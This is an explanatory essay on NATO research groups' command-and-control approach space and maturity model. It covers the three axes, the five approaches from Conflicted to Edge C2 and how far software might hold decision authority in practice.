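# NATO's Command-and-Control Approach Space and Maturity Models, and What They Show About Machine Authority

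## Command and control, and how NATO came to study it

Command and control (C2) is the work of giving a force or a group of organisations its purpose, tasks and limits, and adjusting these as events unfold. Most armies do this through a commander, a staff and a chain of subordinates. From 2003 onward, a series of NATO research groups looked for other ways to do it and for a common scale for comparing them. They produced the C2 approach space, which describes any arrangement by who can make which decisions, who deals with whom and who knows what. They also produced a maturity model, which grades organisations on how many of these arrangements they can use and how well they choose among them.

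### What the words mean

Armies practised command and control long before the phrase existed. NATO's SAS-065 group, which wrote the maturity model, traced the phrase to the military theorist Jomini, who in 1838 headed part of *The Art of War* "The Command of Armies and the Supreme Control of Operations". Later writers commonly treated command as the commander's art and control as the science by which a staff turned the commander's will into instructions. Historians studied the art, while engineers took up the science and by the 1980s were assessing a headquarters as an adaptive control system, in which staff monitor the situation, compare it with the bounds they want to keep it in, order a correction and monitor again.

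Official definitions continued to centre on the commander. The 2008 American definition that SAS-065 quoted equates C2 with the authority and direction that a designated commander exercises over assigned forces. The NATO researchers wanted a definition that did not assume a commander. In NATO's *Exploring New Command and Control Concepts and Capabilities* (2006), an earlier group, SAS-050, argued that a definition based on how one organisation does C2 does not help people looking for new ways of doing it. The group preferred to start from what C2 is for and which functions it must perform.

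In this functional view, command means setting the conditions under which a force acts: the aim, the roles, the rules and constraints, and a way to track progress. A general who tells a brigade to hold a bridge until Friday and not to cross the river is commanding. Control means keeping action within those conditions as circumstances change, as when a staff officer moves a company from the quiet end of the bridge to the threatened end.

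The SAS-065 glossary also includes a definition that draws the line between command and control differently. In 2002, Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann described command as the creative expression of human will needed to accomplish a mission, and control as the structures and processes that command devises to support itself and manage risk. By this definition, no software can command, however capable it is, whereas if command is a set of functions, one has to look at who or what performs them.

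Four more terms need defining, with examples from an earthquake response. An entity is one participant with its own internal C2, such as a charity running a field hospital. The collective is the set of entities taking part, whether or not anyone commands them all. Here it consists of the charity, the army engineers clearing the road, the host country's ministries and the foreign aircrews. The endeavour is the operation they share, in this case the relief effort. A decision right is the power to make a particular choice that others then act on, such as which aircraft lands next on the only usable runway.

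SAS-065 allowed "entity" to mean even a team or a single person, because its members saw the same structure of linked participants at every scale. They took their account of decision rights from *Understanding Command and Control* (2006), by David Alberts and Richard Hayes, two Americans whose writing appears throughout this work. For Alberts and Hayes, a decision right belongs to whoever others accept as the authority on a given choice in given circumstances. That acceptance may rest on law or regulation, or equally on practice, merit or force of personality. The charity's logistician might decide which aircraft lands next, without any written authority to do so, because the logistician has a working radio and the pilots listen.

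### Why researchers expected networks to change C2

For most of the twentieth century, research on C2 meant research on commanders. When computers and digital communications arrived, engineers still designed them as what SAS-065 called "one-way roads of information" to a commander or the command staff. By the 1990s, two developments had made this approach look too narrow. Networks had made it easier for people to exchange information directly, without sending it up and down a chain of command. NATO was also taking part in operations, such as those in Bosnia and Kosovo, where success depended on security, politics and economic recovery together, and where many of the organisations involved took no orders from NATO. No single headquarters could succeed alone in these operations, so researchers asked whether participants who could all see roughly the same picture might coordinate themselves.

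Alberts, John Garstka and Frederick Stein gave this idea its best-known form in *Network Centric Warfare* (1999). SAS-050 later condensed it into a chain of claims:

1. A robustly networked force can share information widely.
2. Wide sharing and collaboration improve each participant's awareness of the situation, and they also improve shared awareness, meaning that participants come to perceive the situation in similar ways.
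3. Shared awareness enables self-synchronisation, in which participants fit their actions to one another without waiting for orders from above.
4. Self-synchronisation makes operations dramatically more effective and more agile.

SAS-050 reasonably called these claims "tenets", since they were premises on which NATO and its members had already begun to reorganise their forces, and the group did not present them as findings. No step in the chain follows automatically from the one before. A network does not help an organisation that refuses to share what it knows, so SAS-065 made the chain conditional on participants being willing and able to share and collaborate. Its members wanted militaries to move from asking who needs to know something to asking who needs to be told it, a change of culture that buying equipment does not bring about.

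The step from shared awareness to self-synchronisation needs the most support. Two people can agree completely about where the flood is and still both drive to the same village. SAS-065 conceded that the original theory had left to the imagination the "magic" that connects the links, and credited *Power to the Edge* (2003), another book by Alberts and Hayes, with explaining it. SAS-050 had been more cautious, and considered its own work on teams, which covers both shared awareness and self-synchronisation, incomplete and relatively immature.

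SAS-065 also complained that many militaries had adopted the networking but neglected the C2. NATO's own term for the programme, Network Enabled Capability, was meant to shift the emphasis from the infrastructure to what people could do with it.

### The research groups

NATO's interest in the subject goes back to 1991, when a working group began to review how well analysts could assess C2 at all. Its successors spent the following decade on method. They wrote a code of best practice for assessing C2, at first for combat only, and by November 2002 had extended it to other kinds of operation. That work exposed the need for a general model of C2, and the next group set out to supply one. (The prefix SAS stands for the Studies, Analysis and Simulation panel, the NATO research body that authorised the groups.)

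SAS-050 worked from March 2003 to December 2005 to build a conceptual model that could represent C2 in general and the new network-centric ideas in particular. Its members, from nine NATO countries plus Australia and Sweden, assembled more than 300 variables and selected relationships among them. The group warned that such a model is never finished, and decided that "reference model" was a better name because it served mainly as a checklist for other researchers. The SAS-050 report also contains an early version of the approach space, with classic military C2 in one corner and the "edge organisation" in the opposite one.

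SAS-065 began in 2006 and worked for about three years. Its charter was to turn the reference model into a maturity model for coalitions of military and civilian partners. The group defined five C2 approaches and five levels of maturity, and compared them with laboratory experiments and with cases ranging from the Bosnia and Kosovo operations to Hurricane Katrina and the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. During this work, its members gave up the search for a best form of C2. They argued that no single approach suits all circumstances, so an organisation should aim for agility, the ability to recognise which approach fits and switch to it.

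SAS-085, which issued its final report in 2013, examined whether agility of this sort is useful. According to NATO's *C2 Agility*, the terms of reference for the group that followed, SAS-085 found that the choice of approach can significantly affect how well an organisation performs and the share of possible circumstances in which it can succeed. It also found that being able to use several approaches could increase that share. An annex to the NATO report considers a question that the earlier work had mostly set aside, whether all the partners in a collective should use the same approach. According to the annex, a uniform approach is ideal where partners trust one another, share objectives and have similar capabilities, and a mixture is better where trust is minimal. The International C2 Institute records that SAS-085 won the 2014 NATO Scientific Achievement Award.

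Military audiences who had heard those findings wanted to know how to improve their C2 agility, and SAS-104 took up that question. Its terms of reference were to spread the ideas, gather more evidence, work with military organisations to put the ideas into use, and explore what agility costs. The effort was small for so large a task, with three countries taking part (Denmark, Sweden and the United States) and "None" entered under NATO resources needed.

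SAS-143 was at work by November 2018, when it presented its plans in NATO's *Agile Multi-Domain C2* (2018). It asked how C2 should work when an operation spans several domains, including cyberspace, and involves organisations that answer to no outside authority. One of its four subgroups studied "non-human intelligent collaborators", which are artificial entities that decide and act alongside people, each complementing the other's decisions. NATO C2COE (2020), a centre of expertise on command and control, included the group in its reference list for that year. The centre later announced the group's final report, which deals with the arrangements best suited to multi-domain operations in contested cyberspace.

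Alberts, for many years a research director at the US Department of Defense, chaired all five groups. Hayes, of the American firm Evidence Based Research, was a member of SAS-050 and SAS-065, and was responsible for integrating the case studies SAS-065 used to validate its model. This overlap gave the groups a continuity of thought that is rare in committee work, but it also meant that the people who proposed the theory led much of its testing. The work did receive some outside scrutiny. SAS-065 had about forty members from many countries, and its report names nineteen peer reviewers, most of whom attended a two-day meeting in Washington to go through a draft. Even so, the groups' validation work is best treated as testing by sympathetic researchers.

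The reports are also research, not NATO doctrine, so no commander has to follow them. SAS-065 openly disagreed with the alliance's official definition of C2, which it thought rested on assumptions that fail when civilian partners are involved. Several years later, the SAS-104 terms of reference still described C2 agility as a concept with "merit and promise" that had yet to become an operational capability, and listed doctrine among what would have to change. The groups still had some practical influence. SAS-065 reported that some participating nations were already using its model in their own reforms.

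### Focus and convergence

The word "command" caused trouble from the start because, as SAS-065 observed, aid agencies and companies associate "command and control" with a rigid hierarchy in which information flows up and guidance flows down. Such partners will not agree to be commanded, and in a large relief operation nobody has the authority to command them anyway. But some person or process still has to do the work that C2 does in an army.

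SAS-065 therefore adopted two terms that Alberts had proposed in 2007. "Focus" means that the participants share an understanding of the situation and some degree of common purpose. "Convergence" is the process by which they direct their information and resources toward that purpose, so that their separate actions begin to reinforce one another. In the earthquake example, focus would be general agreement that the mountain villages come first, and convergence would be the gradual coordination of trucks, aircraft and clinics until the villages get what they need. A commander giving orders is one way to achieve both, but there are others.

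The new vocabulary only partly replaced the old. SAS-065 kept "C2" in its title and in the names of its levels to avoid losing military readers, and added "focus and convergence" where it meant something broader than the traditional meaning of C2. By 2018 SAS-143 had adopted another term, "harmonization", for much the same reason. Some participants are sovereign actors who do not describe their own management as C2.

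### Human command, machine control

The functional definition allows an arrangement that the early groups hardly discussed, called "human command, machine control." People set the aims and limits, while software assembles forces for each task, assigns them and adjusts them as the situation changes. American proponents of mosaic warfare, which builds forces from many small interchangeable units, have proposed this arrangement as a way to act faster than an opponent. In the bridge example, the general would still give the order to hold until Friday, but a program would decide which company goes where.

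Can NATO's approach space, which researchers built to compare arrangements among people and organisations, describe an arrangement like this one? And can it measure how much authority the machines hold, including authority that no rule gives them but that they have in practice because people accept whatever the software proposes? SAS-143 came close to asking both questions. The group hypothesised that an approach keeps its location in the space regardless of how many decision rights pass to non-human entities, though it labelled all its hypotheses "partial and preliminary". If this one is correct, a headquarters full of staff officers and one run largely by software could occupy the same point, and an observer could not tell from the location alone which of the two it was.

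## The three dimensions of the approach space

A headquarters full of officers and one that runs largely on software could occupy the same point in the approach space, depending on what the axes measure. According to NATO's final report from SAS-085, a US Department of Defense working group on metrics introduced the space in 2004, and SAS-050 then adopted it. The members of SAS-050 chose the three axes based on their own experience and a number of historical systems, so the choice is an expert judgement about what matters most in C2.

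### The axes and their end points

SAS-050 defined the axes for a single organisation. Picture a relief agency with a director and five district teams.

The allocation of decision rights runs from "unitary", where one actor holds every right, to "peer-to-peer", where all actors hold equal rights. It covers the decisions an actor normally has the right to make, those it may make in some circumstances, and those it can influence but not make, as well as the power to declare that a decision is needed. Suppose the director picks every helicopter landing site on Monday, then lets each team pick its own on Tuesday. The same people still talk to each other and everyone still reads the same reports, so the agency has moved along this dimension only.

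Patterns of interaction run from fully hierarchical to fully distributed. SAS-050 included in this dimension the number and kinds of participants who interact, how much of substance they exchange, and the medium and continuity of their contact. If teams that used to speak only to the director start calling one another, the agency moves toward the distributed end, even if the director still picks all the sites and the teams tell each other nothing they had not already read.

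The distribution of information ranges from tight control to broad dissemination, where every actor can access every item. The agency moves along this axis when the director opens the flood map to all five teams, since only headquarters staff could see it before. The change gives nobody new decisions to make or new people to talk to.

When SAS-065 turned to coalitions, it kept the three axes but changed what they measure.

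| Axis | Within one organisation (SAS-050) | Across a collective (SAS-065) |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation of decision rights | From one actor with all the rights to equal rights for all | From no rights ceded to the collective to broad ceding |
| Patterns of interaction | From fully hierarchical to fully distributed | From tightly constrained to unconstrained contact between entities |
| Distribution of information | From tight control to access for every actor to every item | From none to broad, judged by whether participants can get what their tasks require |

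The definition of the information axis changed subtly between SAS-050 and SAS-065. A field clinic that can see every road report it needs, but not the army's fuel accounts, has all the information required under SAS-065's definition but falls short of the far end under SAS-050's.

### Two readings of decision rights

The change to the decision-rights axis matters much more. Alberts and Hayes's 2006 book and SAS-050 described how widely an organisation spreads rights among its own members. SAS-065 described how far separate entities have ceded rights for the benefit of the whole endeavour. SAS-085 later stated that the relabelled axis does not cover allocation inside an entity. *Agility C2 Approach Autonomy* (Alberts and Conley, 2015) puts both versions in one line of a briefing slide, "within an entity or to the collective". The same force can score high on one version and low on the other,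 though the slide makes them look like one measure applied at two scales.

Suppose an engineer regiment, a medical charity and a health ministry respond to an earthquake, and they sign an agreement that gives one coordinator sole authority over roads, clinic sites and aircraft. The relief force is at the unitary end if we measure how widely rights are spread, because one actor holds all the rights that matter, but at the broad end if we measure how much the organisations have ceded, because they have given up nearly everything. If they refuse to sign, the positions swap. The three organisations look like peers by the first measure because each keeps its own rights, and they are at the unitary end by the second because they have ceded nothing.

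Spread can be measured across this relief force even though the force is not a single organisation, because an entity can be as small as one person. Alberts (2017), in *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy*, argues that the coalition version also applies inside a military, since a military consists of units with different capabilities and degrees of freedom. An analyst can therefore apply either measure to the same force, and has to state which one.

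SAS-065 did not always distinguish ceding decision rights from spreading them. Its members described Edge C2, the approach in the far corner of the space, as having "the broadest possible distribution of decision rights", and explained that entities keep their rights even when a few of them appear to be making the decisions. This describes spread, although the axis is meant to measure ceding. The all-powerful coordinator fits the definition of broad ceding, but no one would call it an edge organisation.

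The two descriptions are consistent if entities first cede rights to the collective and the collective then shares them out as circumstances require. But a single coordinate is then not enough, because an analyst needs to know both how much the entities have ceded and how many entities now hold the ceded rights.

### Rights on paper and rights exercised

SAS-065 says that the allocation of decision rights reflects "the actual rights exercised by the entities". SAS-050 had earlier treated all three axes this way, intending them to capture how a system works informally as well as its formal structure. An organisation chart is therefore only evidence, and sometimes poor evidence, of where an organisation sits in the approach space.

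SAS-065 recognised that an allocation can be explicit, implicit or emergent. Take again the question of which aircraft lands next on the only usable runway:

- The allocation is explicit if a signed agreement gives the choice to the airport manager.
- It is implicit if the pilots defer to an air force controller because controllers normally do this job, although nobody has agreed to it here.
- It is emergent if no rule or custom points to anyone, and the pilots come to rely on the charity's logistician with the working radio.

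SAS-065 used a narrower definition when it explained its summary chart, where the decision-rights column shows rights "explicitly ceded or transferred" to the collective, whether under a standing agreement such as NATO's or through negotiation on the spot. A researcher who followed that wording would record no decision rights for the logistician, who may be running the airport. The wider definition is better because coalitions of this kind often have little in writing, but using it requires someone to observe what people do.

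SAS-065 also assumed that participants are willing to do what their approach requires. If partners agree to pool their trucks and then withhold them, the group calls this a failure to implement the approach. That diagnosis is useful, but it should not affect the partners' position in the approach space. If position depends on the rights that entities exercise, partners who never let anyone else assign their trucks have not ceded that right, even if they signed an agreement to do so.

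### Why the axes move together

SAS-050 drew the space as a cube with the three factors as its axes, but warned that they were "far from independent". The allocation of decision rights affects who needs to talk to whom. A district team that picks its own landing sites has to start calling the pilots, and it learns things from those calls that nobody had planned to tell it. Over time, what a team knows also affects which decisions it makes. Once one team knows more than anyone else about the northern valley, others begin to leave decisions about the valley to that team.

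SAS-085 called the dimensions logically independent but interdependent in practice. Any combination of the three can be described without contradiction, but some work badly. For example, the district teams could have the right to choose landing sites but be denied weather reports and contact with the pilots. SAS-085 warned of this kind of dysfunction, which can occur when an organisation restricts contact and information without considering who has to decide.

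Because the dimensions depend on one another, a director who changes one coordinate will usually find that the others change some time later. The agency could make the single-axis moves described above, but they might not last long. A coordinate therefore describes where an organisation is but gives little guidance about what its managers can change in isolation.

Distance is a further problem. SAS-085 noted that SAS-065's scales are ordinal, which means that they put positions in order without establishing that the steps between them are equal. Going from no shared information to a little may be a bigger change than going from a little to a lot, or a smaller one. The usual formula for the straight-line distance between positions *a* and *b* is

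*d* = √[(*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + (*a*₃ − *b*₃)²]

Measuring distance in the approach space requires equal steps along each axis and treats a step on one axis as equal to a step on another. When positions on the axes change together, it can also count what is really one change three times. Alberts nevertheless proposes to judge the quality of a C2 arrangement by the distance between its actual position and the most appropriate one. SAS-085 had by then developed quantitative scales, so the distance can be calculated, but the scales alone do not establish how much extra contact equals a given transfer of rights. Until someone justifies that equivalence, "closer to the right approach" is safest when applied to each axis separately.

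SAS-085 represented an approach as a region of the space, because people can carry out the same approach in different ways. This is more careful than Alberts's description of a specific approach as a point.

### Intended and actual position

An organisation can aim for one position and operate in another. Alberts reports that commanders and their staffs usually believe the approach they chose is working as designed, even when the organisation is using a different one. The claim is plausible, but it rests on case studies and anecdotal evidence, which are not enough to estimate how often this happens.

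Alberts gives two kinds of reason why an approach may not work as intended. Key people may not carry it out properly. For example, a brigade commander may announce that company commanders will make their own decisions, then call them every hour with instructions. The supporting systems may also not allow the approach. A cyberattack, or the measures defenders take against one, can cut the links needed to share information widely.

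*Phase Space Shifts in Command Structures in Networked Systems* provides some experimental evidence. Stanton, Walker and Sorensen used data from ELICIT, a laboratory task in which participants share scattered facts to work out the details of a planned terrorist attack. Experimenters had organized some teams as a three-layer hierarchy with separate branches for who, what, where and when, and each branch could see only the pages on its own question. In the "edge" teams, everyone could post to and read every page. The researchers reconstructed who had actually communicated with whom and placed each team in SAS-050's cube.

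At all seven sites that supplied data, from Singapore to West Point, the edge teams and the hierarchies landed in the same octant (one of the eight parts formed by cutting each axis of the cube in half), although they should have been at opposite corners. The typical pattern there was a star, in which information flows to a central participant. At five of the seven sites, the edge teams were more star-like than the hierarchies.

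Stanton and colleagues blamed the experiment rather than the method, which had separated theoretical examples of hierarchies, stars and edge organisations. The hierarchy was shallow enough to resemble a star, and collecting the facts in one place helps a team solve a puzzle with one fixed answer. Edge teams could organise themselves as they liked, and they chose a structure that suited the task. This explanation is convincing, and it is also a good reason to record intended and actual positions separately, because a label such as "edge team" identifies only the rules that the participants received.

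The study is weaker evidence about decision rights, because the researchers derived all three coordinates from records of communication. In those records, a participant who only collects everyone's facts can look much like one who decides the answer for everyone.

### The composite network model

Alberts represents each axis of the approach space as a network of nodes and links, and calls this the composite network model. The model can be used to trace how an organisation ends up somewhere it did not intend.

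For decision rights, the nodes are decision-makers, each with certain rights and some relationship of authority to every other. The interactions dimension concerns the links among decision-makers and between them and their sources of information. The information network consists of sensors and processing centres, linked to one another and to the people who decide. A communications network has to carry all this traffic. Alberts calls the whole "composite" because it combines several kinds of network, which researchers often study separately.

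In these terms, choosing a C2 approach means designing the network of decision-makers, which the information and communications networks should then support. The information and communications networks are judged by the quality of what they deliver, and the network of decision-makers by its distance from the most appropriate approach, a measure that has the difficulties already described.

The three axes depend on one another. Suppose a radio mast collapses at the earthquake airport. The airport manager still has the formal right to sequence the aircraft but can no longer reach the pilots. They turn to the logistician, whose radio works and who in practice takes over the right to sequence the aircraft. Reports from the aircraft now reach the charity first. One communications failure has changed the organisation's position on all three axes without anyone choosing a new approach.

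The networks also keep detail that the coordinates lose. Ten organisations form 45 possible pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible patterns of who is in contact with whom. A single position on the interaction axis represents a great many of these patterns. That position is enough for comparing broad types of organisation, but an investigator who wants to know why the wrong aircraft landed needs the network.

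### Are three axes enough?

The three axes have some support from outside NATO. Stanton and colleagues cite a historical review by Walker and others, which found that the Aston Studies, a British research programme on organisational design, had investigated almost identical dimensions. The NATO researchers appear not to have known of that work, which makes the axes less likely to reflect one group's preoccupations.

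Stanton and colleagues also liken the cube to the result of principal component analysis, a statistical method that condenses many variables into a few. The comparison is too generous, because SAS-050 chose the cube's axes by judgement and they are closely related. Principal component analysis calculates its axes from data to capture as much of the variation as possible, and the resulting components are uncorrelated.

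Three axes can separate organisations that a single scale from less to more networked would group together. An organisation whose director tells everyone everything but delegates nothing would fall somewhere in the middle of a single scale, along with organisations that do a moderate amount of both. A single scale would still capture most of the differences between approaches if rights, contact and information usually expand together, and Alberts describes SAS-065's approaches as lying along the cube's diagonal.

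SAS-050 recognised that the cube was incomplete. Its wider model included how strictly a force enforces constraints, which has no axis in the cube. The group also observed that a force can use different approaches for different functions. An army may centralise its logistics but delegate heavily in ground operations, and a single position for the whole army would then not describe either function.

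Time is the most serious omission. SAS-065 assumed that the frequency of interaction and information sharing, and the allocation of rights, all match the mission's requirements. A coalition that meets weekly while the situation changes hourly violates that assumption, and the space has no separate way to represent the mismatch.

There is a good case for leaving time out of the approach space, because an axis for speed would mix up how people have arranged an organisation with how well the arrangement copes. How fast an organisation needs to be depends on its mission. A daily meeting may be enough during a slow flood but useless during a missile attack. SAS-085 defined stability in the same relative way, calling a situation stable if an entity can respond to its changes in time, however quickly they come. Speed can instead be part of the test of success, as it is when Alberts measures agility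 by the share of missions and circumstances in which an entity meets minimum standards of both effectiveness and timeliness.

Time can also be represented as movement through the space. SAS-050 gave the example of a force that is tightly centralised during a crisis and drops many of its constraints when war breaks out. Stanton and colleagues treat the cube as a "phase space", the set of all states a system can be in, where successive positions form a trajectory. *Combining social network analysis and the NATO Approach Space to define agility* applies this idea to a large military command-post exercise, where the position can vary over time and by function. In *Measuring Dimensions of Command and Control Using Social Network Analysis*, Walker and Stanton extended the analysis to tempo and attributed the observed tempo to the people in the exercise rather than the network.

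Stanton and colleagues' example of a phase space is the Lorenz attractor, which comes from a set of equations in three variables. The system's current position fully determines where it will go next and how fast, but a position in the approach space determines neither. For example, two relief headquarters may have the same rights, contacts and access to reports, but if one confers every hour and the other every morning, the second may learn of a collapsed bridge almost a day late.

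SAS-065 tried to keep frequency of contact out, but its chart of interaction patterns still separates the approaches partly by whether contact is episodic, periodic or nearly continuous. If contact is always as frequent as the mission requires, close partners in a very slow endeavour might need to talk only once a month. They would look barely coordinated on the chart, even though they might share a plan and cede a great deal to one another.

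Decision rights also depend on time. A deputy who has a day to object to a landing plan has a much stronger check on it than one who has thirty seconds, even if the written rule is otherwise identical. SAS-065 insists on looking at the rights people actually exercise, so if the deputy never has time to object, an observer should conclude that the right has in practice passed to whoever draws up the plan. The observer would have to watch the deputy at work to find this out, because the written rules would not reveal it.

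The approach space has no axis for tempo, which matters little when sorting coalitions into broad types. But when some participants act much faster than others, as when software makes decisions alongside people, an analyst should record tempo along with the three coordinates. SAS-050's wider model already has variables for the frequency and continuity of interaction, on time scales from seconds in tactical models to years for a whole enterprise.

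## The five approaches from Conflicted to Edge C2

SAS-065 identified five regions of the approach space, which it called Conflicted, De-Conflicted, Coordinated, Collaborative and Edge C2. They lie between the corner where entities share nothing and the opposite corner, where they share almost everything. According to NATO's report on the maturity model, organisations have used all five approaches, though some far more than others. The group also built maturity levels from these approaches. A maturity level describes the range of approaches a collective could use, whereas an approach describes how the collective is working now.

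The definitions concern relations between entities, whose internal C2 may or may not fit the approach of the collective.

| Approach | Objective | Rights ceded to the collective | Interactions between entities | Information shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicted C2 | None in common | None | None | None, so each entity has only its own |
| De-Conflicted C2 | Keep entities out of one another's way | The right to act without agreed limits | Very limited and occasional | Boundaries and constraints |
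| Coordinated C2 | Make separate plans support one another | Choices about how the plans link | Limited and periodic | What the coordinated areas or functions require |
| Collaborative C2 | Gain much more by working to a single shared plan | A large share of planning choices, some of which later return to the entities | Broad and nearly continuous | What the wider areas of joint work require |
| Edge C2 | Enable entities to synchronise themselves | No explicit allocation, because rights shift with the situation | Unlimited, as required | All available and relevant information |

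### One flood under five approaches

Suppose a river floods a district. An army brings trucks and bridging equipment, a navy brings boats and two helicopters, a civil agency runs the shelters and reads the river gauges, and an aid group runs mobile clinics.

Under **Conflicted C2**, each of the four follows its own plan and tells the others nothing. The army closes the only bridge for repairs on the morning the aid group's trucks need to cross it, and navy boats arrive at a village that the army emptied overnight. SAS-065 reasoned that the total is then less than the sum of its parts, because each organisation has fewer options than it would have working in the district alone. The group calls this a situation to avoid in its summary, but accepts it in some cases in its longer discussion. Clashes between their plans may be unlikely and do little harm, or politics and lack of time may rule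 out anything better, as they can immediately after a tsunami. NATO's final report from SAS-085 treats Conflicted C2 as an option but not as a form of collective C2, since the entities operate entirely independently.

**De-Conflicted C2** begins when the four divide the problem by area, function, time or level of command. The army takes the north bank, the navy takes the south bank and the islands, and the aid group's convoys get the bridge between six and nine each morning. Each organisation only has to accept limits on its actions and know where those limits are, so partners with very different equipment and habits can work this way. SAS-065 thought the approach suited stable problems that can be split into independent parts, and expected the result to come close to the sum of the separate efforts.

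De-Conflicted C2 breaks down when a problem crosses the boundaries between organizations. If a levee fails and thousands of people flee from the north bank to the south, the army's trucks are still across the river from the people who need them. Redrawing the boundary takes another round of slow planning, and in a war an opponent can choose to attack at the boundary.

The four keep separate plans under **Coordinated C2** but link them. The army agrees to reopen the eastern road by noon so that the clinics can follow its engineers, and the navy carries the civil agency's assessors on flights it was going to make anyway. Their planners meet every evening. They also begin to pool resources that none of them owns, such as space on the bridge. SAS-065 recommended this approach for problems that can still be split into parts, but whose parts affect one another to a limited extent. The group expected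 linked efforts to achieve more than separate ones but to take more time, since each extra link can lengthen the planning. It described the resulting process as "slow" and "reactive". If the eastern road washes out at ten in the morning, the clinics may not hear about it until the evening meeting.

**Collaborative C2** requires all four organisations to write a single plan together. They agree to put the eastern towns first, reassign roles and lend one another resources. Army fuel goes into navy boats, and soldiers staff the agency's shelters. Contact is nearly continuous, and people deal with colleagues on the same task as much as with colleagues from their own organisation. SAS-065 considered this approach indispensable when a problem cannot be divided into independent parts, as when the pumps that save one town raise the water in the next. Planning may take less time than under Coordinated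 C2, because the organisations can prepare their own parts in parallel once the shared plan is ready.

The drawback is that participants depend on one another, so if the army keeps its fuel after all, the navy's boats stop. SAS-065 compared the pooling of risk to insurance, and the approach fails the same way an insurance pool does, when members stop contributing. An aid group that must look neutral to keep its access to some villages may be unable to join.

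In **Edge C2**, the four work without a formal process for deciding who does what. All of them can see the same live picture of the water, the roads and one another's vehicles, and any of them may act on it. A boat crew reports that a hospital is losing power. The nearest army truck with a generator turns toward it, a clinic team offers beds, and a helicopter crew collects the two patients who cannot wait. The group breaks up when the power is back.

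SAS-065 thought Edge C2 suited highly dynamic, uncertain and complex situations. It requires a robust and secure network that reaches every participant, a deep shared understanding and, for many militaries, a change of culture. SAS-085 added that an approach that generates heavy information traffic is a poor choice when the available systems cannot carry it, or when the extra work delays access to something critical. If the network fails during the flood, the truck driver can still choose where to go but cannot find out where the need is greatest.

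This advice combines two tests. The choice among De-Conflicted, Coordinated and Collaborative C2 depends on how cleanly a problem divides, while the case for Edge C2 rests mostly on pace and uncertainty. SAS-085 later put all four on one hypothetical scale of complexity, from De-Conflicted C2 at the low end to Edge C2 at the high end, but a single scale hides cases where the two tests give different answers. Flash floods in four separate valleys change by the minute, yet each organisation could take one valley and rarely need to speak to the others. A reservoir above the whole district that rises a centimetre a day changes slowly, but nobody can divide the problem up. Asking about division and pace separately is more useful than asking how complex the flood is.

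### How Collaborative C2 hands rights back

In SAS-065's account, Collaborative C2 transfers decision rights twice. The entities first give a considerable share of their rights to the collective, which uses them to set the common aim and the plan. The collective then delegates back to the entities the right to draw up supporting plans and to adjust those plans together as events unfold.

Before the plan is made, the navy gives up its freedom to send its two helicopters wherever it chooses. The four decide together that the helicopters will move patients out of the eastern towns, and the navy then regains the choice of crews, routes and landing sites. If fog closes in, its officers can arrange with the army to move the patients by boat and truck, without asking everyone to rewrite the plan.

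The navy gave up a free choice about how to use its helicopters and received a choice within limits that all four members had set. It can no longer, for example, send them to film the damage for a recruiting campaign. To place the collective correctly, an analyst has to know who set the limits on the navy's decisions. An analyst who only counted the decisions that navy officers make each day might conclude that the navy had ceded very little.

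Somebody must also judge whether a change of transport still fits the plan. That decision right could belong to the navy, the partners affected by the change or a coordinator. SAS-065 allowed for "positive control", in which a superior follows the partners' direct dealings and intervenes only when they conflict with higher-level requirements.

### Why there are two gaps

SAS-065 drew the five approaches as boxes along the diagonal of the cube. The middle three touch, but there are gaps after Conflicted C2 and before Edge C2.

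The gap after Conflicted C2 is between having no collective C2 and having some. Even a single agreed boundary between the army and the navy gives the collective something to uphold and improve.

Edge C2 differs from Collaborative C2 in how decision rights are allocated. From De-Conflicted to Collaborative C2, entities cede more and more of these rights through deliberate agreements. In Edge C2, the allocation emerges from their dealings with one another and can change from hour to hour. During the hospital rescue, the truck driver might make most of the choices, and an hour later a helicopter pilot might. The table's entry for Edge C2 therefore describes how rights get allocated, while the four entries above it describe how many the entities have ceded. This is why Edge C2 fits awkwardly in the far corner of the approach space.

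The middle three approaches touch in the approach space because SAS-065 thought they differed in degree and found their exact boundaries hard to define. This reasoning is convincing for De-Conflicted and Coordinated C2. The army and navy might begin by dividing their areas with a line on a map, then share one convoy and later another, without noticing when they moved from one approach to the other.

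The border between Coordinated and Collaborative C2 looks sharper than the drawing suggests, and a third gap there would have been defensible. Crossing it replaces the linked plans of separate organisations with a shared plan that belongs to all of them. SAS-065's list of requirements also changes at this point, from fixed exchanges of information on a need-to-know basis to changing exchanges on a need-to-share basis. Elsewhere the group wrote of "tipping points" as entities move from exchanging information to building a shared understanding and then to sharing resources.

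SAS-085 later pooled six sets of experiments to measure where simulated collectives fell in the space. Each axis runs from 0 to 1, but two of the averages for decision rights fall just outside that range because the statistical model had to estimate values for approaches that some experiments left out.

| Approach | Decision rights | Interactions | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicted C2 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
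| De-Conflicted C2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Coordinated C2 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Collaborative C2 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Edge C2 | 1.08 | 0.44 | 0.98 |

The largest step in decision rights, 0.58, is between Collaborative and Edge C2, where SAS-065 drew its gap. Interactions hardly change between those two approaches, and the difference was not statistically significant. SAS-085 also could not reliably separate the first three approaches by information. The group still concluded that each approach has its own region, because their positions differ when all three axes are considered together.

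These numbers support the gap less strongly than they appear to, because the experimenters chose the allocation of rights when they set up each approach, and it stayed fixed during the runs. The big step before Edge C2 therefore reflects how they interpreted the definitions. The experiments could produce findings only about interactions and information, which were free to vary.

### Rights that nobody is using

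SAS-065 warned that an Edge collective can look as if it is using another approach, because the same behaviour can "arise from a different set of causes". For example, a few people may appear to make all the decisions while everyone else still has the right to make them.

Suppose the navy's operations officer assigns every boat in the flood for a week, including the army's and the aid group's. The four organisations may have signed an agreement giving the officer sole authority over boats. Or the officer may have the best radar picture, and the others, who are all free to redirect boats, may see no reason to interfere. The radio logs would be the same in both cases.

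The difference shows when the officer makes a mistake, such as sending the boats to a village that the aid group knows is empty. Under the signed agreement, the aid group's coordinator has to ask the officer for a change and wait, whereas in the Edge collective the coordinator redirects the boats and the crews follow the new directions.

This case shows a tension in SAS-065's definitions. If position in the approach space depends on the rights entities exercise, the Edge collective is a hierarchy throughout its quiet week, because only the officer exercises any right over boats. But the group's account of Edge C2 depends on counting rights that people hold but don't use.

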